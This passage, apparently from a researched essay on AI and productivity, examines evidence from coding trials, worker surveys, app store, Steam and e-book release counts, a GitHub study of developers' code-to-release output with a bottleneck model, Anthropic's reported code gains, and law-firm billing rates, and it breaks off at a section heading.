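These results may be consistent with METR's slowdown. A novice takes longer to do a task by hand, so a tool can fail more often and still save time. Field experiments on programmers also tend to measure output by counting completed tasks or lines of code. Becker and colleagues point out that those counts can rise without productivity rising, for instance if AI writes three lines where a person would have written one.

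All these gains came from what Quispe and Xu call first-generation tools, which propose text that the worker must read, adapt and insert. Second-generation tools, or agents, can edit files, run tests, read the error messages and try again. They reached the mass market between November 2024 and May 2025. METR's first trial took place around this changeover, when Cursor could already act as an agent, but with early models. So neither the 26% gain nor the 19% slowdown should be quoted as an estimate of AI's effect on programmers in late 2026.

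Agents may also change which jobs people attempt, and a trial that times jobs from a fixed list would not measure this. Quispe and Xu followed 5,346 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In the month when developers first visibly used Claude Code, the number of programming languages they worked in rose by 2.5, from an average of 0.9. Some may have installed Claude Code because they were about to start a project in an unfamiliar language, so the tool may not have caused the whole rise.

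### Why felt speed is a poor guide

Because there are so few experiments on current tools, many claims about AI at work rely on surveys. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more *value* they produced, the medians were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes some low-value work very quick. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week for a project that hardly needs one.

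To answer either question, people have to imagine doing last month's work without AI. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, even though they had just done similar jobs with and without it. They also reported the hours METR used to measure the slowdown, but for that they only had to note how long each job had taken.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to do so. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more measures. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the value they were adding. Two people are a tiny sample, but their answers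 were the same kind of evidence Altman relied on when he reported that programmers were ten times as productive.

Logs of people's work with AI avoid some of these problems. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used logs from seven METR technical staff and estimated that Claude Code sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the overall gain, because they cover only tasks that people chose to do with the agent.

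Self-reports also vary with the scale of the question. In March 2026, the median respondent to Anthropic's staff survey reported a fourfold increase in output. A month later, the company said AI was "well short of" doubling the pace of its progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes these could both be true, because progress also depends on computing power. In a survey summarised by Orrell (2026) in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, executives at a wide range of firms gave a far smaller figure, 0.2 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year.

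Developers' refusal to work without AI for $50 an hour shows that they value the tools, but speed may not be the only reason. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A tool that saved no time could still be hard to give up if it made the work less tiring.

### Tests built from paid work

Some newer benchmarks test models on the kind of work that people are paid to do. OpenAI's GDPval compares models' work with that of experienced professionals on realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 matched the professionals soon after the benchmark's release. Yet in February 2026 Epoch still considered AI's economic effects muted, and concluded that even GDPval was a poor leading indicator of automation.

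The Remote Labor Index is much harder. It contains 240 freelance projects worth an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include architectural drawings, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and decide whether a paying client would accept it.

The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects (six) at launch. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the top score reached 15.8% (about 38 projects) less than eight months later, with Fable 5. Better models were probably not the only cause. The testers had also given agents more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project, and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work. Anthropic has since released newer models than Fable 5.

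The work was also hard to grade. For a bathroom design, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a proper view of its crude 3D model. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety tried in place of people passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.3%. Firms that rely on AI to check AI's work could likewise accept work that people would reject.

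A freelancer might still save hours by starting from a draft that a client would reject, but Epoch's experience shows why that is not guaranteed. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from Epoch's work and forecast when they would succeed.

| Task | What the AI produced | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | When Ho expected even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild an interactive website for an economic model | A working site with wrong results and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
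| Write an article from supplied data | A readable draft with many small errors | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to two websites | Most of the text on one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho gave the AI about 40 comments on its article over two rounds, and still decided that rewriting it from scratch would be easier.

By October, Epoch had built a larger collection of its staff's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research. Hong and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% of the points on a marking scheme. This does not mean that the models finished 65% of the tasks. Someone still has to find and fix what is missing, which might take five minutes or might take longer than doing the whole task by hand. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested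 six models, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

High test scores are most likely to mean faster work when the work is easy to check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 and added more open-ended tasks. Models kept improving quickly on tasks with checkable answers, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Programmers do a lot of checkable work, so many of them may be working considerably faster by now. The trials described here found nothing close to a tenfold gain, but none compared late-2026 tools with working unaided.

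## Counting new apps, games and books

Trials of AI tools become hard to run once programmers refuse to work without the tools. Counting finished products avoids this problem, because nobody has to give up AI or record how long a task takes. App stores list their new releases, so anyone can count them.

### Judge's question

Mike Judge, the programmer who asked where the flood of new software was, had worked in software for at least 25 years. He was an early user of AI coding tools and thought they made him about 25% faster. Then he read about METR's first trial, in which developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and he began to wonder whether he was mistaken too.

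So Judge ran a trial on himself. Kling quotes his description in *AI and Software Productivity*. Before each task, Judge estimated how long it would take by hand. He then flipped a coin, used AI only if it came up heads, and recorded when he started and finished. The estimates let him compare tasks of different sizes. Because he made them before the toss, a habit of guessing too low would affect both groups of tasks equally.

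In *Where's the Shovelware*, Judge (2025) reports that after six weeks, AI appeared to be slowing him down by a median of 21%. The difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it, and he calculated that he would need another four months of data to learn whether AI sped him up or slowed him down. But if AI had doubled his speed, he says, the result would already have been significant, so he could rule out a gain that large. The data come from only one person, who knew when he was using AI and had just read that it might slow him down.

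Judge then charted everyone else's output, using counts of new releases in the app stores and on Steam (the largest online shop for PC games), new web domains, and new public code repositories, the online folders where programmers keep their projects. He argued that if AI had made so many developers so productive, there should be a flood of shovelware, which is low-quality software turned out in bulk. He found that the charts were "flat at best", with no visible change when AI coding tools came into wide use.

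The main strength of the evidence was that it covered four series, with different rules for publishing. Apple reviews each app before selling it, while anyone can open a code repository for free. A change in one shop's rules could hide a boom there, but it probably couldn't hide one in all four series.

But Judge concluded that nobody was shipping more than before, and he told developers who disliked the tools that they weren't falling behind. Flat totals don't support either claim, because some people may have shipped more while others shipped less. marco's *Why aren't you using AI to get rich* quotes a passage in which Judge allows that the tools might work someday, but wants "objective proof of them having an impact on actually shipping things".

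### The first replies

Justin Searls, a programmer, replied within days that most of Judge's data stopped around March or April 2025, just when he thought coding tools became good. He argued that agents had been useful for only about four months and that only early adopters were using them. He had just spoken to a manager whose team had unlimited access to Anthropic's AI, and none of the developers had used it in August.

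Searls also offered some shovelware of his own, a small program he had built in about three hours at the computer over two days. Writing it by hand would have taken weeks, so he wouldn't have bothered. He thinks one such project is enough to show that the tools can do something new, whatever the charts look like. That is a fair defence of the claim that AI is useful now, but Judge was testing the much stronger claim that it had made developers in general extraordinarily productive.

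Other programmers replied that they were writing plenty of new software but publishing none of it. They made scripts for themselves, tools for colleagues and prototypes to throw away. One of Kling's readers calls this "home production" and describes using AI for dozens of jobs that once required a professional, including repairs to expensive household items. None of that work appears in an app store. But private work could explain a flat chart only if people were making many more private programs and hardly any more public ones. If they published a constant share of what they made, the public count would rise too.

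Kling guessed that Judge was better than 98% of developers, and so too good to benefit from Claude. Kling, who had last programmed in Notepad, a bare text editor, used Claude to build a website in a couple of weeks. He believes it would have taken him years alone. Judge's skill may well explain his coin-toss results. It is a weaker explanation for the charts, which would have included any apps that beginners published.

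NYKevin (2025) called Steam a useless measure in *We should be seeing 10,000 Tetris clones on Steam*, a comment on the technology news site LWN, because Steam had dropped its vetting of games long before the AI boom and had been full of shovelware ever since. That is a good reason not to treat the presence of bad games as a sign of AI. But Judge was looking for growth, and bad games can still arrive faster at a shop that is already full of them.

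### New apps double

An early sign of change came from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where people announce things they have built in posts marked "Show HN". In *The shovelware cometh*, Santo (2026) reports that the monthly number of these posts more than doubled in a year. Santo had found Judge's question compelling in September 2025 and now expected a flood of new software. Posting takes little effort, so a post is weaker evidence than an app that has passed Apple's review.

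The app counts soon followed. The figures below are estimates by Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app stores, as reported in *The Vibe Coding Effect* (Tilley, 2026), *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) and *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* (TechSpot). The 2024 figure is calculated from the growth rate for 2025.

| Period | New apps in Apple's App Store | Comparison |
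|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 890,000 | The record for a full year |
| 2022 | About 420,000 | The low point |
| 2024 | About 460,000 | 48% below 2016 |
| 2025 | About 600,000 | Up 30% on 2024 |
| January to March 2026 | 235,800 | Up 84% on a year earlier |
| January to June 2026 | About 560,000 | Double the year before |

Growth was still speeding up in the spring. Subtracting the first-quarter figures from the half-year totals, which are rounded, gives about 324,000 new apps for April to June 2026, up more than 110% from roughly 152,000 in the same months of 2025.

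A second firm, Appfigures, estimates that new releases on Apple's store rose 80% in the first quarter (Digital Today, 2026), close to Sensor Tower's 84%. It also reports a 60% rise for Apple's store and Google Play, the main shop for Android phones, combined. The combined rate must lie between the two stores' separate rates, so releases on Google Play grew by less than 60%. In April, releases rose 89% on Apple's store and 104% on the two combined, so Google Play must have grown by more than 104%. How Google admits apps or how Appfigures counts them may partly explain such a large swing within weeks, but one month of data is too little to tell.

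AI may not have caused the rise, since app releases also go up and down for other reasons. Developers published a record 890,000 apps in 2016 without any coding agents, and the annual number then fell by more than half. But the timing of the recent rise fits AI well. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) notes that a surge in late 2025 coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that set off a boom in AI-assisted coding. The mix of apps also changed. Games remained the largest category, but utilities moved up to second place and productivity apps entered the top five for the first time. One might expect small tools like these from people who use coding agents to solve a problem they have.

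Many of these people aren't programmers. According to TechSpot, developers drove the earlier boom, while people with little or no coding experience are mainly driving this one. They describe the app they want in ordinary language to a service such as Replit or Bolt.new, which writes it for them. This answers Judge's question about the missing flood, but we can learn much less from it about the claim that programmers had become ten times as productive. A hundred thousand beginners who each publish one app would raise the count by a hundred thousand even if no professional worked any faster.

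The count can also miss gains by professionals, because a company that uses AI to add ten features to its existing app publishes no new app. Even if professionals had made every extra app, the increase would be well short of tenfold. The App Store gained about 38,500 new apps a month in 2024 and about 93,000 a month in the first half of 2026, or 2.4 times as many.

### Slower growth on Steam

Games are a harder test because code is only part of the work. Most also need art, sound and a design that is fun to play. Steam is useful to researchers because developers must disclose their use of generative AI when they submit a game. The effects of this rule first appeared in February 2024.

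According to fragwyz's *Three years of AI on Steam*, releases without such a disclosure rose from about 1,030 a month to 1,320, and those with one rose from about 13 a month before the rule to 530. Total releases grew by about 77%, from roughly 1,040 to 1,850 games a month, over more than two years. The App Store's total grew by more than that in a single year.

Depending on the months compared, games with an AI disclosure account for 60 to 90% of Steam's growth. This doesn't show that AI caused that much of the growth, because a developer who would have released a game anyway, but now uses an image generator instead of an artist, adds to the number of games with a disclosure without adding to the total. The disclosures also provide little information about programming. In one week of June 2026, about 120 of just over 300 new games carried a disclosure. PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* found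 many that used AI for music and other assets, and one whose developer had used it only for the logo in the shop.

Steam was also growing before this, with releases rising every year from 2019 to 2023, according to *Is building games faster really better*, a post on the Godot game engine's forum. The sharper rise in 2024 and 2025 was mostly in games that, by the end of 2025, still had too few buyers and players for Valve, Steam's owner, to give them the shop's full features. Valve calls these "limited games".

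### What the flat charts had shown

The boom of 2026 is consistent with Judge's reading of his charts. Sensor Tower's growth rates imply about 128,000 new apps in the first quarter of 2025, shortly before his data ended, up 11% from a quarterly average of about 115,000 in 2024. That rise is easy to miss on a chart where the numbers are still far below their 2016 peak, and it is far from the exponential growth Judge was looking for.

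GitHub's figures support the same conclusion. Its *Octoverse* (2025) reports that developers merged (accepted) 43.2 million pull requests, or proposed changes to programs, a month in 2025, 23% more than a year earlier. But the number of accounts also grew by about a quarter, so the number of accepted changes per account barely changed. We can estimate the growth in accounts from India's 5 million new ones, which were a little over 14% of all new accounts. That implies about 35 million new accounts worldwide, and GitHub ended the year with 180 million in total.

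Judge's charts were good evidence about the tools people used up to early 2025. Those tools were widely available and many users said they were hugely productive with them, but output barely rose. The charts were nearly worthless as evidence about agents, because hardly anyone had used one by the time the data ended. By mid-2026, anyone who still cited them to describe current AI would have been wrong by a factor of two about the number of new apps on Apple's store alone.

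Searls's objection held up better than most arguments that AI's effects are delayed. He didn't make a firm prediction, since he gave no date for the surge in releases, but he did say which tools had changed and when. App releases rose from about 280,000 in the first half of 2025 to about 320,000 in the second half, and then rose sharply. If they had stayed flat through 2026, his explanation would have looked weak.

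Where one person could make a product and put it on sale alone, output rose within about a year of the tools becoming good. If the count of new apps stays flat for longer than that, it is strong evidence against a capability claim.

### Three times as many books

Writers had useful AI tools before app makers did. ChatGPT could write fluent prose when it came out in late 2022, well before any model could reliably build a working program. New books multiplied before new apps did, as we would expect if output in markets open to anyone responds quickly to better tools.

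The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel used Amazon's listings to count new e-books. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* reports between 80,000 and 100,000 a month from the start of 2020 to mid-2021, about 120,000 by late 2022, 140,000 to 150,000 through 2023, and about 300,000 by late 2025. Monthly releases therefore grew about two and a half times from late 2022. The usual summary, that they tripled, is right or slightly low if the comparison starts in 2020.

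Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway. Monthly releases rose by about 30,000 over the year and a half before ChatGPT, and at that pace they would have reached about 180,000 by late 2025. The other 120,000 books a month are a reasonable first guess at AI's contribution, though assuming steady growth is crude.

Evidence from software that detects AI-written text supports this. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that such text was detected in more than half of the books released in 2025. Detectors make mistakes, and a book can contain some AI text without being mostly written by AI. But if the share is roughly right, fewer than 150,000 books a month were free of AI text at the end of 2025, not far above the monthly total before ChatGPT.

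The new books were worse on average. They sold less well and received fewer ratings and lower star ratings, and the growing share of books with AI text drove the decline. Readers could still benefit, because they can skip the bad books, and the number of moderately successful books rose.

Reimers and Waldfogel also found that books with AI text did worse mostly because of who wrote them. The people who used AI tended to be authors whose books would have found fewer readers anyway, much as beginners make up a large part of the boom in apps. Authors who had published before language models arrived used AI too. They released more books than before, while the number they wrote without AI held steady, so AI seems to have added to their work rather than replaced it.

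To estimate what all this was worth to readers, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated consumer surplus, the amount by which the value of a purchase to the buyer exceeds its price. They used a nested logit, a model of choice that sorts the options into groups and allows those within a group to be close substitutes. In a textbook version with *N* equally appealing books in a group, the benefit of having them all to choose from grows in proportion to

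(1 − σ) × ln *N*

where σ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher when the books are more alike. Tripling the number of books adds about 1.1 × (1 − σ), whether readers started with a thousand titles or a million. If the books were perfect substitutes, σ would be 1 and the extra titles would add nothing. Books that appeal to fewer people than the existing ones add less than the formula suggests.

By this method, AI books raised consumer surplus by 7% in 2025. *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), a retitled version of the paper, calls the gain only modest. Either way, readers benefited, but by a small fraction of what the growth in titles would suggest. The same may be true of apps, since downloads from Apple's store rose only 2% in the half-year when the number of new apps doubled.

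## Why much more code produced only somewhat more software

A count of new apps includes those made by beginners, so it can't show whether experienced programmers are finishing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers who were already writing code on GitHub before they adopted the AI tools studied. They measured each developer's output at six stages, from lines of code to released software. The developers wrote many times as much code but released only about 30% more software.

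### Following developers from code to release

AI coding tools came in three generations. The first was autocomplete, which GitHub Copilot made popular in 2022. The second was supervised agents, such as Claude Code, which work while the developer watches. The third was autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely, which work on a task alone and return a pull request.

Adoption of these tools wasn't random, and people often try a new tool just when they are about to do a lot of work. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that extra work would look like an effect of the tool. Demirer and colleagues therefore paired each adopter with a developer who had not adopted the tool, had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks, and had opened a pull request on the matching date.

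Demirer and colleagues took data for the partner in each pair from the same week one year earlier. By 2025, many developers who showed no sign of using AI were probably using it privately, and those who did avoid it may have been less active in general. Using the earlier data reduces both problems. They followed each pair for 30 weeks and based their main estimates on the last ten, after people had finished experimenting.

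As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program so that it runs the same way on different computers). Adopters of each had a burst of activity that mostly faded within about five weeks. The lasting change in commits (batches of edits that programmers save together) was 23% for Docker, which may really make people more productive. For GitHub Pro, with a sample of only about 1,200 people, it was 14%, which they treat as no effect. Supervised agents raised commits by 109%, so a burst of activity after adoption probably explains only a small part of their effect.

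The table shows the percentage increase at each stage. The last column adds up the unrounded figures.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
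| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not measured | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues round the totals to 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. These totals add up estimates from different groups of people. The autocomplete estimate comes from developers who adopted Copilot in 2022, before agents existed, and the other estimates come from people who adopted agents in 2025. Compounding the gains instead of adding them would give about 280% more commits but only 33% more releases. Autonomous agents have no release estimate because they can't publish releases themselves.

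### How much of the gap comes from the counting

Lines of code exaggerate how much is lost between writing and releasing software, because AI tends to write longer code than people do. Pull requests are a fairer starting point. Supervised agents raised pull requests by 65% but releases by only 20%, so more than two thirds of the gain was still lost before release.

The percentages also give every developer equal weight. If one person goes from one commit a week to two and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. AI helped occasional programmers most. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active quarter. If we weight each quarter by its earlier output, total commits rise by about 70%, not 109%.

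Another choice probably makes the estimate for releases too low. To calculate a percentage change, Demirer and colleagues included only developers who had published at least one release in the weeks before adoption. This left only 2,800 of the roughly 17,300 Claude Code users whose commits they analyzed, and it excluded anyone who published a first program because of Claude Code.

A release has no fixed size either. A team that publishes a new version every month could put three times as many improvements into each one without changing the number of releases. Releases also take time to prepare, and their number was still rising gradually during the 30 weeks.

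Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but hardly at all among users of Copilot's supervised agent or Codex. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether Claude Code was better or attracted more skilled programmers. Better models do seem to have helped. Among the earliest Claude Code users, the gain in commits had levelled off by autumn 2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. The data on developers end in March 2026, so the estimates mostly describe models that are now about a year old.

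All of this activity took place in public projects, so the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use.

### More new apps, but no more early use

A released program may have no users, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new products in four software marketplaces up to May 2026. For three of those marketplaces, they measured early use by adding up the ratings or installations that each month's new products received in their first three months.

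| Marketplace | New products per month, earlier | New products per month, 2026 | Total early use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 | Roughly flat |
| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025), after years of decline | About 60,000 | Roughly flat |
| Chrome Web Store, for browser extensions | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 | Falling, as it was before agents |
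| SourceForge, mainly for desktop programs | No clear change | No clear change | No data |

Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for why app use stayed flat. The new apps may be worse, because AI makes code easier to write but developers still have to test a product, polish it and find out what people want. Or the apps may be as good as before, but people have limited time and no easy way to discover them. The data can't distinguish between the two. A useful test would be whether people who install a new app keep it as long as they used to. If they do, poor quality is probably not the main problem.

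A growing share of new apps found almost no audience. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. Demirer and colleagues therefore reject the idea that, although total use was flat, people benefited by switching to apps that suited them better.

That argument is weaker than the finding about total use. The share of apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but if the number of new apps doubled, a third more apps would still have reached ten ratings. Books followed that pattern. The average new title got worse, but the number of moderately successful titles rose.

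Demirer and colleagues also warn that ratings and downloads are imperfect measures of an app's value to its users, and that an app may take more than three months to attract an audience. Apple's count of new apps kept rising after their data ended, so the test of early use is worth repeating with newer data.

### How a bottleneck limits output

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software development as a series of stages. Each stage combines work from the previous stage with new effort, such as reviewing a change before it goes into the product. If AI multiplies the code but reviewers work the same hours, much of the extra code is of little use.

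For a single stage, let *X* be the work that AI assists, *H* the human work and *Y* the output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that neither input can easily replace the other, the formula is

Y = (aX^-3 + (1 - a)H^-3)^(-1/3)

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the AI-assisted work. The elasticity is 0.25, so the exponent is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3.

Suppose *a* is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so output is also 1. If *X* doubles, *X*^-3 falls to 0.125. The sum in the brackets is then 0.5625, and output rises 21% to 1.21. Ten times as much *X* raises output by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount, because *X*^-3 can't fall below zero and the human term stays at 0.5.

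This example illustrates one stage and is not an estimate for software. In the version that Demirer and colleagues fitted to the autocomplete results, the weight on earlier work is about 0.75 and the gain passes through five stages. With those values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which fits Demirer and colleagues' view that agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

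The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. In the one-stage example, unlimited *X* would double output if the elasticity were 0.5 and multiply it by eight if it were 0.75. At 1 or above there is no ceiling. Demirer and colleagues assume that every stage has the same elasticity, and they call their evidence suggestive. Their value is low largely because the increase falls so steeply between lines (228%) and files (51%). If we leave out lines and start from files, an elasticity of 1 fits the remaining autocomplete figures about as well.

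The model also keeps human effort at each later stage fixed, but people can change how they spend their time. Suppose a developer in the one-stage example spends half the week writing code and half reviewing it, and AI makes writing ten times as fast. With the same split, output rises by 26%. If she instead cuts writing to about 15% of the week and spends the rest reviewing, output doubles.

In an interview with Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer similarly advises firms to make teams smaller and put more resources into the final stages. This is harder when someone else does the reviewing, as in open source, where a developer with spare time can't make a project's maintainer review code faster.

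### When AI does the reviewing too

A bottleneck limits output only until AI can do that step too. In the one-stage example, *H* stands for review, and AI could increase the amount of review just as it increased the amount of code.

| Code (*X*) | Review (*H*) | Output (*Y*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.51 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.00 |

Making code ten times as plentiful raises output by 26%. Making review ten times as plentiful afterwards multiplies output by almost eight. Someone who had seen only the first step could badly underestimate the second, so small gains in releases up to early 2026 are weak evidence that later gains will also be small.

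How much additional software AI-written code leads to depends on whether people still have to check it. If a developer can check five AI-written changes an hour and has four hours a day to do it, at most 20 changes a day are useful, even if the AI writes 2,000. Demirer and colleagues call this partial automation. Under full automation, nobody needs to check the AI's work, so checking no longer limits how many changes are useful.

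Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a Claude reviewer that reads every proposed change to the company's code. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so this is an improvement, but most of them would still have got through. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with the code Claude writes.

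Once review is fast, another step will be the slowest, perhaps deciding what to build or finding users. Anyone who blames a bottleneck should name the step, so that others can check whether work is piling up there. If review is the bottleneck, pull requests should wait longer and reviewers should spend more of their week on them. If neither happens, review is probably not the bottleneck.

### Anthropic's 45-fold increase in code

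The largest reported increase in code comes from Anthropic. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports on the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. In the third quarter, the average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. The prospectus doesn't define a contribution or give the share of Claude's code that goes into products without human changes.

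For the second quarter, Anthropic had reported an eightfold increase and called it "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". This figure may not be comparable with the later one, because it describes the code a typical engineer merged, while the later figure is an average, which a few people running many agents could raise a great deal.

Anthropic has also published a figure for merged pull requests, which come later in the process than writing code. Engineers merged 67% more of them a day as they used Claude Code more, according to Anthropic's page on the tool's contribution metrics. This figure is older than the 45-fold one, so the gap partly reflects better models.

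In the one-stage example, 45 times as much code raises output by 26%, the same gain as from ten times as much. If Anthropic has sped up review and testing too, the gain could be many times larger. We can't tell from the code figure alone which is closer to the truth. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. This suggests a gain far below 45-fold, though the estimate covers research as well as engineering.

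Some of Anthropic's other evidence is closer to what customers receive. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error in the company's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken one person four years. Customers benefit directly when fewer of their requests fail, but this is one example that the company chose to publish.

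To show that products improved in proportion to the code, Anthropic would need to apply the same measures to 2024 and 2026. It could report how many new features each engineer delivered, how many customers still used them after three months, and how many failures occurred per million requests. It could also report how much of the new code was still in use six months later, since agents may write a lot of code that other agents soon replace. Independent engineers could judge the value of a random sample of changes from each year without knowing which year each change came from.

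Outsiders can make a rougher check by reading the release notes. If each engineer's final output had risen 45-fold, a team of the same size would now deliver in a week what took it most of a year in 2024.

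## Legal services: prices, revenue and access

Law should be one of the first trades that AI changes, because lawyers work mostly with text, which language models handle well. That makes it a good place to test the third link, from more output to lower prices or larger quantities for buyers. *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox* (Chang, 2026) cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal tasks in the US. It also cites a benchmark in which AI tools finished jobs such as summarising documents six to eighty times as fast as lawyers did. In February 2026, investors were worried enough about the threat from AI to sell shares in legal-data companies.

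Legal help is also expensive, and many people go without it. The median partner at a large US firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, according to Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (2026). Chang reports that low-income Americans get inadequate help or none with 92% of their civil legal problems. If AI made legal work much cheaper, plenty of people would want to buy it.

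### Five predictions in one

Someone who says that AI will make law cheaper may be predicting lower hourly rates, fewer hours on each case, more cases, more people who manage without a lawyer, or higher profits for law firms. These can move in opposite directions. For a firm that bills by the hour,

revenue = number of cases × hours per case × hourly rate

The client's price for one case is the hours multiplied by the rate. Suppose AI halves the hours that each case takes.

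| What happens | Cases | Hours per case | Hourly rate | Price per case | Firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 40 | $500 | $20,000 | $2 million |
| The firm changes nothing else | 100 | 20 | $500 | $10,000 | $1 million |
| The firm doubles its rate | 100 | 20 | $1,000 | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Lower bills attract more clients | 250 | 20 | $500 | $10,000 | $2.5 million |

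If the firm needs only half the lawyers' time for a case and doubles its hourly rate, clients pay the same as before and the firm's profit rises, but a survey of hourly rates will show prices doubling. If it instead keeps its rate, each client pays half as much, and the lower bills may attract so many new clients that lawyers work more hours in total (5,000 instead of 4,000). So neither rising rates nor busier lawyers would prove that AI has failed to speed up legal work. The best evidence would be the full price of comparable cases, but hourly rates are much easier to find.

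### Large firms are charging more

Rates at large firms have risen quickly. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports data the bank Wells Fargo collected from more than 140 firms, including 69 of the 100 highest-grossing in the US. Their revenue rose 12.4% on a year earlier, while their lawyers worked 4.8% more hours, so revenue per hour rose about 7% (1.124 ÷ 1.048 ≈ 1.07). Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* (2026) calls the rise in billing rates a record. It also credits "increased productivity", but law firms generally use that word for hours worked per lawyer, which would fall if lawyers used AI to finish early.

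The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026) also shows that legal services cost 6.3% more in October 2026 than a year earlier. Most of the increase came in January, when the index rose 5%, probably because firms set new rates at the start of the year. The Bureau's *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026) shows that prices for business and commercial legal work rose 9% between December and April.

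Much of this was general inflation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Indexes* (2026) shows that producer prices overall rose 5.5% in the year to June. Legal services became only slightly more expensive relative to other producer prices.

Posted rates at small firms fell after adjusting for inflation. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) summarises billing records from more than 60,000 mostly small and midsized firms that use software from the company 8am. Hourly rates in the first half of 2026 were the same as a year earlier at three of the four sizes of firm, and 4.3% higher at the other. But firms earned 3 to 5% more for each hour they billed, so clients saw little benefit.

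Hourly rates have therefore not fallen at large firms as predicted, and the evidence that they have fallen at small firms is weak. Profits have risen, as predicted. The average firm's profit grew 13% in 2025, according to LawSites' *Legal Tech Spending Surges 9.7% as Firms Race to Integrate AI* (2026), and Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) found that profits grew faster than revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

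Those profits may not have come from AI tools. Thomson Reuters traces the rise in rates to 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Some of the revenue also doesn't depend on lawyers using AI. LawFuel says a meaningful part of the new work comes from the boom in AI investment, because companies need lawyers when they build data centres and raise money for them.

### Why clients may not get the saving

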